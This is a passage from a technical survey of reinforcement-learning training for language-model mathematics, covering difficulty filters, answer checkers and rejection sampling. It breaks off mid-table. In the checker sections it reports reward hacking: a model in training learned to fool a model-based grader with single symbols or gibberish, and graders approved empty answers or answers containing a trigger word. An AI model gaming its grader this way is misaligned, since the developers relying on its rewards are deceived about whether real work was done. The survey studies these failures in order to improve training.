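Bae and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen2.5-3B, which they first fine-tuned on about 1,100 worked solutions. For each prompt, the trainer generated 16 rollouts and kept the prompt if the share of correct rollouts fell within a chosen band. It continued until it had a batch of 16 prompts. This is online filtering, because the pass rate comes from the model being trained. The reward also included format and language terms, but the filter used only accuracy.

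| Pass rates kept | Average score on five mathematics benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| All (plain GRPO) | 26.3% |
| Above 0 and below 1 | 27.3% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9% |
| Above 0, including 1 | 24.9% |
| Below 1, including 0 | 24.2% |

The five scores listed for the band from 0 to 1 average 28.1%, so either the reported average or one of the scores is a misprint. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the band from 0.3 to 0.7 raised the average from 39.6% to 41.8%. The gains of up to 12 points mentioned in the abstract are relative to the model before reinforcement learning, on a single benchmark. The gain over plain GRPO on that benchmark was 4.8 points.

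In the last two rows, replacing all-wrong groups with other groups lowered the average by 1.4 points, even though it should increase the share of the batch that has a gradient. The format and language rewards may be involved, since they can give unanimous groups a gradient. Alternatively, differences of a point or two may be noise, since the tables list one score per setting and a single problem out of 30 changes an AIME score by 3.3 points.

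Narrow bands also take more compute. The band from 0.4 to 0.6 passed plain GRPO's best validation score in fewer than half as many updates, but the trainer had to generate many more rollouts to fill each batch, and training took longer overall.

### The same range on a different scale

A developer can write the widest of these filters as a rule that keeps a group if its mean score is strictly between 0 and 1. The rule works when right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, because the mean is then the pass rate. But *DAPO* scores wrong answers as −1. With k right answers out of eight, the mean is then (k − 4)/4, which is strictly between 0 and 1 only if k is five, six or seven. The filter silently drops groups with one to four right answers, even though they contain both right and wrong answers.

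The effect depends heavily on the difficulty of the prompt:

| Chance of solving the prompt | Groups kept, wrong answers score 0 | Groups kept, wrong answers score −1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 83% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 36% |
| 0.8 | 83% | 78% |

On the second scale, a filter meant to select mixed groups selects easy prompts instead. The batches still fill up, and accuracy on them looks good because hard prompts have almost disappeared. In the closest published comparison, Bae and colleagues kept only prompts with pass rates above 0.4. That run averaged 23.8%, the lowest of all their GRPO runs, though its filter also kept groups in which every answer was correct.

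Adding a constant to every score causes a different error. If every rollout earns a format bonus of 0.1, wrong answers score 0.1 and right ones 1.1. A group of eight wrong answers then has a mean of 0.1, so the filter keeps it even though it provides no gradient. The filter also drops a mixed group of 16 with one wrong answer, because its mean is 1.0375. A band from 0.3 to 0.7 would select pass rates from 0.2 to 0.6.

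These errors are easiest to make in OpenRLHF, because its filter takes a range of scores. One option replaces the reward of any response cut off at the length limit with a fixed number, such as −0.5. A developer might build the same rule into a custom reward function and, as the library's examples do, return one number for both training and filtering. A group with two right answers, four cut-off ones and two ordinary wrong ones would then have a mean of exactly 0, and a strict filter would drop it.

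OpenRLHF's project page specifies scores from 0 to 1 and gives `0.0 1.0` as the filter's range. According to the training guide, the filter drops samples outside that range. Read literally, this would keep every group scored in zeros and ones, including groups in which every response has the same score. To behave like *DAPO*'s filter, the trainer has to average the scores within each group and drop groups that average exactly 0 or 1, but the guide specifies neither step. A developer can check this by running a group with identical scores of 0 or 1 through the filter. Bae and colleagues' algorithm includes the endpoints, but their results tables exclude them. With limits of 0 and 1, the inclusive version would filter nothing.

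NVIDIA's trainer and SWIFT, another training library, avoid the problem by testing for zero spread, which rescaling doesn't affect.

A threshold above zero brings the problem back. On scores of 0 and 1, requiring a standard deviation of at least 0.458 keeps groups with pass rates from 0.3 to 0.7. On scores of −1 and 1, every standard deviation doubles, so the same threshold keeps every mixed group of eight.

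### A pass rate from another model

Offline filtering measures pass rates once, before training, and removes prompts that look too easy or too hard. This avoids generating rollouts during training only to discard them. But a pass rate depends on the model that made the attempts. Big-Math's solve rates, for example, are for Llama-3.1-8B, and a much stronger model would easily solve many of the problems that Llama solves only some of the time.

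Bae and colleagues tried offline filtering that kept problems with pass rates from 0.2 to 0.8. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 28.4% when the pass rates came from a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 26.3% when they came from its own starting checkpoint, which was no better than plain GRPO. Also ordering the problems by difficulty changed these averages to 27.8% and 26.7%, respectively. Online filtering with the same range averaged 29.8%, 1.4 points above the best offline version.

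They also recorded the batches that the online filter chose during a run and measured how often four models failed on them. The model in training failed about half of its attempts throughout, as the filter was designed to ensure. The starting checkpoint failed more often on later batches, so the filter was choosing harder problems as the model improved. An offline filter based on that checkpoint would have removed many of these harder problems before training began. It would also have kept problems that soon became useless. If a model starts out solving a prompt 70% of the time and later solves it 98% of the time, then 85% of its later groups of eight attempts will be entirely correct.

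Surprisingly, the model's own starting checkpoint was a worse guide than a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One possible reason is that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's pass rates on the recorded batches were higher than the starting checkpoint's but lower than the finished model's, so they may have been closer to those of the model being trained over the whole run. This is only a guess, because the ranking of the two varied by benchmark.

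### A pass rate from too few attempts

Even the current model's pass rate is only an estimate when it comes from eight rollouts. If the model solves a prompt 10% of the time, all eight attempts fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 0.43. With 16 attempts the probability is 0.19, and with 64 it is about 0.001. Conversely, after eight failures, a 95% confidence bound still allows a pass rate as high as 31%. (A prompt can also look unsolvable because the verifier rejects right answers, and more attempts won't reveal that.)

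The effect of noise in the measured pass rate depends on whether the filter drops the group or the prompt. Dropping a group of eight wrong answers with equal rewards loses nothing, whatever the prompt's true pass rate. Deleting the prompt from the dataset can remove one that the model might have solved in the next group. In the notation for K(m) and K(s), the items are groups if the filter drops groups and prompts if it drops prompts, and the same measured pass rate is exact for a group but noisy for a prompt.

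When the band is narrow, the noise matters even if the filter drops only groups. With 16 rollouts, a band from 0.4 to 0.6 accepts groups with seven, eight or nine right answers. If the model has a 50% chance of solving a prompt on each rollout, the filter rejects 45% of that prompt's groups. With eight rollouts, the same band accepts only groups with exactly four right answers, and the filter rejects 73%. A developer who halves the group size to save compute therefore makes the filter much stricter without changing its thresholds.

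The rejected groups are often usable. A group with two right answers out of eight falls outside the band from 0.3 to 0.7, but its update multiplier is 87% of the maximum. On a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time, 38% of groups contain exactly one right answer. GRPO would strongly reinforce that answer, but the filter discards the group. The filter may therefore be a poor choice if the aim is to teach the model problems it can barely solve.

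### Skipping prompts by their history

Online filtering pays for rollouts that it then throws away, so some methods predict a prompt's difficulty before generating anything. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Act Only When It Pays*, do this with a method called GRESO, which uses each prompt's past rewards. If the most recent z groups for a prompt all had zero variance, GRESO skips the prompt with probability

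1 − pₑᶻ

Here pₑ is the chance of trying the prompt again after one unanimous group. If pₑ is 0.5, GRESO skips the prompt half the time after one such group and 87.5% of the time after three in a row. It never rules a prompt out permanently, so an unlucky group of eight failures does limited harm.

To check that a prompt's history is informative, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B over several epochs, or passes through the dataset. Of the prompts with zero-variance groups in a given epoch, more than 90% had already produced one in an earlier epoch. But the relevant probability for a filter is the reverse, that a prompt with a zero-variance group in its past will produce another. That was roughly 80%. The other 20% or so became useful again, and a filter that deleted every prompt with such a history would have removed them too.

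GRESO made generation up to 2.4 times faster than dynamic sampling and whole training runs up to twice as fast, with comparable accuracy. Late in training, only about 20% of prompts in the Qwen run gave mixed groups, and at that rate dynamic sampling needs around five times as many rollouts as plain GRPO. Some of GRESO's speedup therefore comes from avoiding extra rollouts that plain GRPO never generates.

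The usefulness of the reward history also depends on the reward itself. GRESO treats a group as uninformative when its rewards are identical, so under a length penalty like Yu's it would skip hardly any prompts.

### Predicting difficulty from the prompt

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested a filter that needs no earlier attempts at a prompt. At each step it takes 24 candidate problems and predicts the model's chance of solving each one, using a linear regression on the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. The trainer then generates answers for the six problems with predictions nearest one half, plus two others chosen at random.

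Every method in the comparison could generate the same number of tokens, counting those in groups it discarded. The filter helped on two of six small Qwen and Llama models. It raised accuracy on held-out mathematics problems by 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B (54 random seeds) and by 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B (60 seeds). Scoring the candidates takes time, so the gains fell to 1.0 and 0.5 points at equal training time.

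The filter draws 24 problems for every eight it trains on, so it also moves through the dataset three times as fast as plain GRPO, which might help by itself. Singh and colleagues therefore added a control that picked eight of the same 24 at random. The control trailed the filter by 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B and by about one point on Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the gains came from the choice of problems.

Simpler filters did worse. One that resembled GRESO gained 0.6 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and one that used the dataset's own difficulty levels gained almost nothing. *DAPO*'s dynamic sampling lost 1.8 points because the groups it discarded counted against the budget. Bae and colleagues report averages without such a budget, so some of their improvement may come from extra sampling.

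Singh and colleagues found a more basic problem when they looked at where the filter helped. In every setting with the default learning rate, it increased the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 percentage points, which is desirable according to the p(1 − p) argument. But accuracy rose in only some of those settings, and they weren't the ones where the share had risen most. The filter measured difficulty well enough, but a pass rate near one half was a poor guide to how much the model would learn.

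The average predicted success of the 24 candidates was a better guide to whether the filter would help. The filter tended to help when this average was below one half, where choosing problems near one half made the training data easier. Singh and colleagues noticed this pattern after the fact, then made six predictions before running new tests. Five held, but four of those predicted no gain, which was the usual result anyway. Two tests that aimed the filter at a predicted success of 0.25 gave stronger evidence. Compared with a target of one half, this lowered accuracy by 2.8 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 1.0 point on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which removed the gain on both models.

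The remaining benefit is mostly an early lead. When Singh and colleagues doubled the training budget on Qwen3-0.6B, the filter's lead shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5. At the original budget, doubling plain GRPO's learning rate on the same model closed the whole gap. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a learning rate that started at double the usual value and fell steadily to zero brought plain GRPO within half a point of the filter. Researchers should therefore retune the unfiltered run's learning rate before crediting a difficulty filter with a gain of a point or two.

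## Answer checkers in mathematics: a matched string or a correct answer

Accuracy filters and difficulty filters both rely on a checker's mark for each answer. If those marks are wrong, a filter can select the wrong groups even when it uses the right metric, on the right scale and from the current model.

### How a rule-based checker compares answers

A rule-based checker extracts the final answer, usually from a box requested in the prompt. It then normalizes the string, for example by removing spaces, and compares it with the reference answer. The simplest checkers require identical strings, so they reject 0.5 when the reference is 1/2. More elaborate ones also compare numbers within a tolerance or use algebra software to test whether two expressions are equal.

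Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their value and ran them through four checkers. Acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%, and difficult algebra caused few of the failures. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures for the default configuration of Math-Verify, a widely used library from Hugging Face, and a period after the answer could be enough to cause one. Another checker accepted every rewrite it could parse, but it couldn't parse 12.7% of them. If a trainer scores parsing errors as 0, each of those becomes a false negative.

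The same checker also accepted some wrong answers. Its numerical tolerance is 0.01% of the reference answer, so it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. It accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. AIME answers never exceed 999, so a developer who tested the checker only on AIME would not find this error.

Models don't write all these variants equally often, so Xin's percentages aren't error rates for a training run. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured error rates on real responses to problems from four training datasets, using GPT-4o to judge correctness. More than 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average. On Skywork-OR1, a harder dataset, they rejected up to 22%. They also rejected a larger share of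 correct answers from stronger models, apparently because the problems that only those models solve have more complicated answers.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report a higher figure, 38.5%. This is the share of rejected answers that were right, although the abstract describes it as a share of all responses. They had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer the Big-Math problems four times each, and collected 226,000 boxed answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of these were right, and a manual check of 200 found one mistake. The share of right answers that the checker rejected must be lower than 38.5%. With about a million responses in total, it would be at least 10%, which is in line with Huang and colleagues. The most common cause of these mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by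 formatting and notation.

### How model-based checkers fail

A language model can recognize that "180 minutes" and "3 hours" are the same answer, which rules often miss, but it also accepts more wrong answers than rules do. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The model-based checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. There are exceptions to this pattern. One reward model in the survey accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

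Some of these false positives have nothing to do with mathematics. Language models used as checkers have approved responses that consisted of a single colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought Process:". *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tested a 20-billion-parameter grader on 114 constructed cases from MATH and found it 99.1% accurate, but its one error was accepting an empty answer. Its only two errors on similar AIME cases also involved empty answers. High accuracy on these tests does not make a grader safe to train against, because a model in training can produce empty answers at any time. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, five of ten training runs against a model-based checker collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

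### What a zero-variance filter does with random errors

Suppose a checker accepts 5% of wrong answers, each independently of the others. If all 16 answers in a group are wrong, the probability that it accepts at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 0.56

More than half of these groups therefore look mixed, and a zero-variance filter keeps them. Every positive example in such a group is an error. About two-thirds of the kept groups have only one, which gets an advantage of +3.87, the same as a lone right answer would get.

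False negatives have the same effect on groups of right answers. If the checker rejects 5% of right answers, 56% of groups of 16 right answers look mixed, and a lone rejected answer gets an advantage of −3.87. Larger groups make both problems worse. At the same 5% error rate, 34% of groups of eight would look mixed, compared with 96% of groups of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*.

A batch of 1,000 groups might contain 400 that are all wrong, 400 that are all right, and 200 mixed groups with eight right and eight wrong answers each. Zheng and colleagues saw about this share of mixed groups late in training.

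| True content of the group | Generated | Kept with a perfect checker | Kept with 5% errors of both kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 wrong | 400 | 0 | 224 |
| 8 right, 8 wrong | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 16 right | 400 | 0 | 224 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 648 |

The checker is right 95% of the time, but 448 of the 648 groups the filter keeps (69%) pass only because of the checker's errors. The filter needs far fewer rollouts to fill a batch, so it appears more efficient.

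The filter is only part of the problem, because GRPO would train on those 448 groups even without it, and they would make up 45% of the batch. The filter replaces groups that have no reward differences with more groups like the 648 it keeps. This raises their share to 69% but doesn't change the ratio of bad updates to good ones. A group with a single error also has about half the update multiplier of an evenly mixed group (0.24 against 0.5).

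When a checker's errors are random, each answer in a group of 16 wrong answers is equally likely to get an undeserved reward, so every answer's expected advantage is zero. The updates make training noisier without consistently favoring any kind of wrong answer. Errors that depend on the content of the response can favor one kind consistently. For example, a checker that always accepts a lone colon gives it a large advantage whenever it appears in a group of rejected answers. Once every rollout is a lone colon, all the rewards are 1, and the filter drops the group as solved.

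### Errors that affect a whole group

Rollouts for the same prompt share a reference answer and often a way of writing the result, so a checker tends to misgrade several of them together. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) estimated a correlation of 0.53 between checker errors in the same group, using 24,998 groups of eight responses from a small Qwen model. With that correlation, averaging eight marks reduces the noise only as much as averaging 1.7 independent ones. Xin notes that part of the correlation may come from prompt difficulty. If a checker errs often on hard prompts and rarely on easy ones, errors cluster by group in the pooled data even when they are independent within each prompt.

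The clearest case is a wrong reference answer. If the model solves the problem in all 16 rollouts, the checker rejects every one, and the group looks the same as one in which the model failed 16 times. A zero-variance filter drops the group. A difficulty filter records a pass rate of zero and may discard the prompt as too hard. In a dataset where 5% of the reference answers are wrong and another 5% of the problems are beyond the model, half the prompts that appear unsolvable would be sound problems with wrong reference answers.

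A wrong answer key does more harm if one rollout reaches the same wrong answer. The filter then keeps the group because its rewards are mixed, and GRPO reinforces the mistake while making the 15 right answers less likely. Unlike a random error, the error in the key recurs whenever the model trains on the prompt.

Xu and colleagues measured how many prompts a checker wrongly treats as unsolved. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 hard problems, with eight rollouts per prompt, and had language models recheck the rollouts. Early in training, the rule-based checker found no right answer for 50% of the prompts, while the language models found none for 35%. So about 30% of the groups that a zero-variance filter would have dropped as all wrong contained at least one right answer. If the checker's errors were independent, it would rarely reject every right answer in a group that had several. Even a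 checker that rejected 40% of right answers at random would reject all four in a group only 2.6% of the time. But Xu and colleagues took the problems from a collection they had built to study false negatives, so the gap should be smaller on an ordinary dataset.

### Training with a better checker

Huang and colleagues compared checkers by training Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR, a set of competition problems. One run used Hugging Face's rule-based checker. Another used a hybrid, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter language model rechecked only the answers the rules had rejected. Averaged over six benchmarks, the best checkpoint scored 55.0% in the rule-based run and 57.3% in the hybrid run, which took 25.7% longer.

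Over 98% of the answers that the hybrid accepts are right, but the rules, not the language model, accepted most of them. In a separate test on DeepScaleR responses that the rules had rejected, 30% of the answers that the language model accepted were wrong. These errors can make an all-wrong group look mixed. The hybrid's gain suggests that the benefit of recovering right answers outweighed the harm from these errors, at least while the model being trained had not learned to exploit them.

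In a third run, the model being trained did learn to fool the checker. For this run, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the same small language model to be a better checker, which raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall, the share of right answers it accepts, from 0.49 to 0.62. After about 450 training iterations, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's estimate of correctness fell. The model being trained was submitting single symbols, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of gibberish. Its best checkpoint averaged 55.6%, barely better than with the rules alone. With a different checker, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, the reward and the estimate did not diverge in training, possibly because a strange answer had no intermediate reasoning to steer.

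In *TinyV*, Xu and colleagues also used a small language model to recheck rejected answers, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5%. Nearly all of this gain came from a benchmark they had built from answers that are hard to check, where accuracy rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. The average gain on the other three was 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise found that a strong model-based checker matters most when answers are hard to verify. If a dataset's answers are plain numbers, a developer may gain little from a model-based checker, and adding one would create a new way for training to go wrong.

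Switching between rule-based checkers may matter even less. Xin recomputed the advantages for the small Qwen model's groups under four sets of comparison rules, from exact string matching to flexible numerical comparison. Between any two sets, at most 0.83% of groups had a response whose advantage changed sign. All four sets used the same extracted answers, so the test didn't measure the effect of differences in extraction.

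### How much error training tolerates

Several studies have found that training can still work when a surprising number of answers are marked incorrectly. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on programming problems and inverted all the test results for randomly chosen groups. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the average score on held-out problems stayed within one point of the clean runs. The confidence interval at 20% ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a loss of more than one point is possible.

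Inverting whole groups is the least harmful kind of noise for GRPO. Inverting an all-wrong group makes it all correct, so it still has no gradient and a zero-variance filter still drops it. In a mixed group, inversion reverses every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one, so at 20% it is smaller but still has the right sign. Errors on individual rollouts can also make unanimous groups look mixed, as in the table. When Plesner and colleagues inverted 10% of individual rollouts instead of whole groups, the best score was 0.864 (from only two runs), compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 for clean training.

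*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a general condition for random errors. Let

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

When J is positive, the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, and the theory predicts that noise mainly slows learning. At zero the checker's marks carry no information, and below zero training makes the model worse. With 5% errors of each kind, J is 0.9, which is why the crowded batch in the table needn't ruin a run. Checkers with the same J can still lead to different scores. In the paper's programming experiments, as Gupta and Joshi report them, two checkers both had a J of 0.3, but the one with mostly false positives led to a score of 14.6 and the one with mostly false negatives to 16.0. Training without checker errors reached 20.8.

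Wrong reference answers do more harm to training. An earlier study had reported that models trained on entirely wrong answers performed within 5% of those trained on correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked that study's data and found that at least 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. These answers had been mislabeled because the original references omitted valid alternatives or the checker failed to recognize equivalent forms, so the earlier study had not tested training on entirely wrong answers.

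Zhu and Kang removed the correct reference answers and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the wrong ones that remained. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 points lower than with correct references and about the same as when the model was rewarded just for putting an answer in a box. With 10% of references wrong, the average loss across benchmarks was 1.5 points. They also tried *DAPO*'s dynamic sampling with half the references wrong, and it still scored more than 3 points below ordinary GRPO on clean data. This is expected, because the filter keeps groups with mixed rewards whether some rollouts are correct or some match a wrong reference. The wrong references were the model's own earlier mistakes, so it would have produced them fairly often.

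Gupta and Joshi reconcile most of the conflicting results by separating random errors from errors a model can learn to cause. In one experiment they cite, a checker that accepted any response containing the word "python" reduced accuracy on arithmetic tasks from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. An average false positive rate doesn't capture this risk, because a trigger that almost never appears in the first batch adds almost nothing to the rate.

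The explanation is persuasive, but the evidence comes from a narrow set of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones, while Llama models improved little or got worse. A model that improves under random rewards will also seem robust to bad checkers. In another study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the marks inverted on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% on clean data, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% inverted.

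### When the model stops boxing its answers

A lenient extraction rule can change how a model writes. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the default checker compared the reference with the boxed answer or, if there was no box, with the last number in the response. Some models gradually stopped boxing their answers during training. A checker that credited only boxed answers removed this drift without lowering accuracy.

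The lenient rule avoids penalizing a correct solution for its formatting. But it gives boxed and unboxed answers the same reward, so it does nothing to preserve the habit of boxing them. It can also reward an unfinished solution. Singh and colleagues limited responses to 380 or 768 tokens, depending on the model, and a response cut off in mid-calculation would count as right if its last number happened to match the answer. It is unclear whether this contributed to the drift.

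An accuracy score from the same lenient checker wouldn't show the drift, since the checker accepts both formats. The model's score could still fall on a benchmark that requires a box, even if its mathematics were no worse. Singh and colleagues warn that the drift can bias a comparison between training methods in either direction. A strict checker avoids this, but if the starting model rarely uses boxes, its unboxed right answers would get no reward, and a zero-variance filter would drop many of its groups as all wrong. That model might need some training on the format first.

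### What each checker counts as success

The choice of checker determines which behavior the training rewards. For a problem whose reference answer is 1/2, four kinds of checker would treat the same responses differently:

| End of the response | Exact string in a box | Equal value in a box | Box, or else last number | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 in a box | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
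| 0.5 in a box | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Usually accepts |
| "One half" in a box | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Usually accepts |
| "So it is 0.5", no box | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Depends on its instructions |
| Cut off just after an intermediate 0.5 | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Should reject |
| Nothing in the box | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Occasionally accepts |

Some of these rejections are false negatives only if the designers don't care about format. If other software will read the answer from the box, the strict checker is right to reject an unboxed 0.5.

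*AutoVerifier* (2026) points out that whether two answers are equivalent can depend on the question and the scoring criterion. For most problems, a checker should accept 12/36 when the reference is 1/3. But if the problem is to reduce 12/36 to lowest terms, that checker would reward the model for copying the fraction from the question. A language model can distinguish these cases if it sees the question, which a rule that compares only the two answers does not use. All four checkers in the table test only the final answer, so they also accept right answers reached by bad reasoning.

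## Rejection sampling: keeping samples by final answer or reward-model score

GRPO makes the wrong answers in a group less likely, which limits the damage from right answers that rest on bad reasoning. Rejection sampling lacks this correction because it discards the wrong answers and trains the model to imitate the rest, so the filter determines everything the model learns from.

### Sampling, keeping and imitating

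*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this loop for language models. The model writes a rationale (a step-by-step explanation) and an answer for each question. The trainer keeps the rationales whose answers match the reference, fine-tunes the original model on them, and uses the fine-tuned model to write the next set of rationales. *STaR* explicitly states the assumption behind the filter, that rationales leading to right answers are better than those leading to wrong ones.

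The loop stalls once the model can't solve any new problems. For the problems it fails to solve, STaR puts the right answer in the prompt, asks the model for a rationale, and removes the hint before training. The filter still checks the model's answer against the reference, but this tests very little because the model can copy the answer from the prompt. These rationales still sped up learning on arithmetic. With them included, a 6-billion-parameter model scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times as large.

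Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) is a close relative. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, describe it in three steps:

1. Sample n responses to each prompt, usually from the current model.
2. Keep the responses with the highest reward, typically those that the checker marks right.
3. Fine-tune the current model to maximize the sum of log π(a | x) over the kept responses, where π(a | x) is the probability the model gives to response a after prompt x.

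STaR writes one response per question and restarts from the original model each round, while RAFT samples several and continues from the current model.

Every kept response has the same weight in that sum, so a lucky guess counts as much as a careful derivation. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) accordingly treats RAFT as a policy-gradient method whose reward is either 1 or 0. Easy prompts have more total weight than hard ones because they produce more correct answers. With four samples per prompt, a prompt the model solves 90% of the time contributes 3.6 examples on average, and one it solves 10% of the time contributes 0.4.

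The second step can also go wrong when all four responses to a prompt are wrong, because they all tie for the highest reward. The formula that Xiong and colleagues give for an improved version, RAFT++, keeps every response whose reward equals the maximum for its prompt. They describe the method as training only on correct answers, so they presumably exclude these ties. A developer who implemented only the formula would train the model to imitate all its wrong answers to the hardest prompts.

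Rejection sampling is still common. *MMFineReason* (2026) describes a dataset of 1.8 million reasoning traces. Its filtering process, which included comparing final answers with references, removed roughly 20% of the data. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) used rejection sampling between two stages of reinforcement learning. *Aryabhata* (2025), which describes a model for an Indian engineering entrance exam, sampled four solutions per question and kept about 350,000 with matching final answers. This filter ensures only that the answers match, although the paper claims that it ensures logical correctness.

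### How guesses and harmless errors pass

Suppose a model solves a five-option question soundly 10% of the time and otherwise picks an option at random. Out of 100 samples, 10 are sound and 90 are guesses, of which 18 happen to be right. The filter keeps the 28 samples with the right answer, but only 10 of them (36%) contain sound reasoning.

Drawing more samples per question lets lucky guesses into the data for more questions. If the model can't solve a question and each guess has a 20% chance of passing, at least one of eight guesses will pass 83% of the time. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledged that STaR collects many poor rationales when chance alone often gives the right answer.

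Further rounds can remove most of these guesses. A sound attempt passes the filter five times as often as a guess, so each round multiplies the odds of sound reasoning by five. If the model learned to reproduce the kept samples in exactly the same proportions, 36% of its attempts at the question would be sound in the next round. The samples kept from that round would be 74% sound, and those kept a round later would be 93% sound.

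A more reliable shortcut is harder to remove. If sound reasoning always gives the right answer and the shortcut does so 90% of the time, each round multiplies the odds of sound reasoning by only 1.11. If the model has memorized the answer, the odds never change. If slips mean that sound reasoning passes only 60% of the time while a shortcut passes 80% of the time, the shortcut becomes more common each round. This calculation ignores the habits that real training carries from one question to another. Still, it suggests that a final-answer filter favors reliable reasoning, whether or not that reasoning is sound.

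Guessing rarely works when the answer can be any number or expression, but other flaws still get through. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted the flaws behind right answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which they had trained with a reward for the final answer:

| Flaw | Example | Count |
| --- | --- | --- |
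| Unchecked precondition | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalizing from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming a rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle Step | Suddenly writing the right value after steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
| Unproven assumption | Assuming a triangle is equilateral, which happens to give the maximum the question asks for | 18 |
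| Error that doesn't affect the answer | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Miracle Steps may come from memorized answers. Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and examined its 64 leading candidates. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of the problems with other flaws. They take this as a sign that the model memorized answers during pretraining, though they describe the link as a correlation. If they are right, many Miracle Steps are shortcuts that repeated filtering can't remove.

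### How often right answers rest on flawed reasoning

Published rates of sound reasoning among right answers depend heavily on the difficulty of the problems and the strictness of the reviewers. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, had mathematics graduate students review solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to 146 competition problems. The models got 117 final answers right, but the reviewers found the reasoning sound in only 58 of those solutions (49.6%). On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, none of the 13 right answers had sound reasoning. The reviewers were strict and failed any solution with even one step that didn't follow from the previous ones.

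Some of the problems came from OpenMathReasoning, a dataset that developers use for imitation training. Guo and colleagues write that 57.7% of the solutions they sampled from it are flawed. In their results table, however, 57.7% is the share of right answers with sound reasoning, which would make the flawed share 42.3%.

Son, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*, used a more lenient standard. They counted a solution as spurious if it left an error uncorrected or gave too little support for its answer, but not if the model had corrected its own mistake. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, 32 of 100 solutions with right answers were spurious. The sample contained only problems that four models had all answered correctly, so the rate might be higher on harder ones.

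Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, found that flawed reasoning was more common among correct answers to harder problems. Training on mathematics seemed to matter more than model size. On AIME problems, a smaller share of correct answers had flawed reasoning for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics than for a general 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which more often skipped steps or made logical errors.

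Mang and colleagues also tested larger models on 32 questions, chosen because every solution in which their small model reached the right answer had been flawed. Reviewers found flaws in 4 of the 29 solutions in which GPT-5 reached the right answer, and in 12 of 25 for o4-mini. Stronger models can therefore have the same problem, but the rates are a poor measure of how common it is on ordinary questions.

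### Why filtering by answer still works

Despite all this, a final-answer filter can produce large gains. Xiong and colleagues compared training methods on three mathematics benchmarks, tuning each method separately:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
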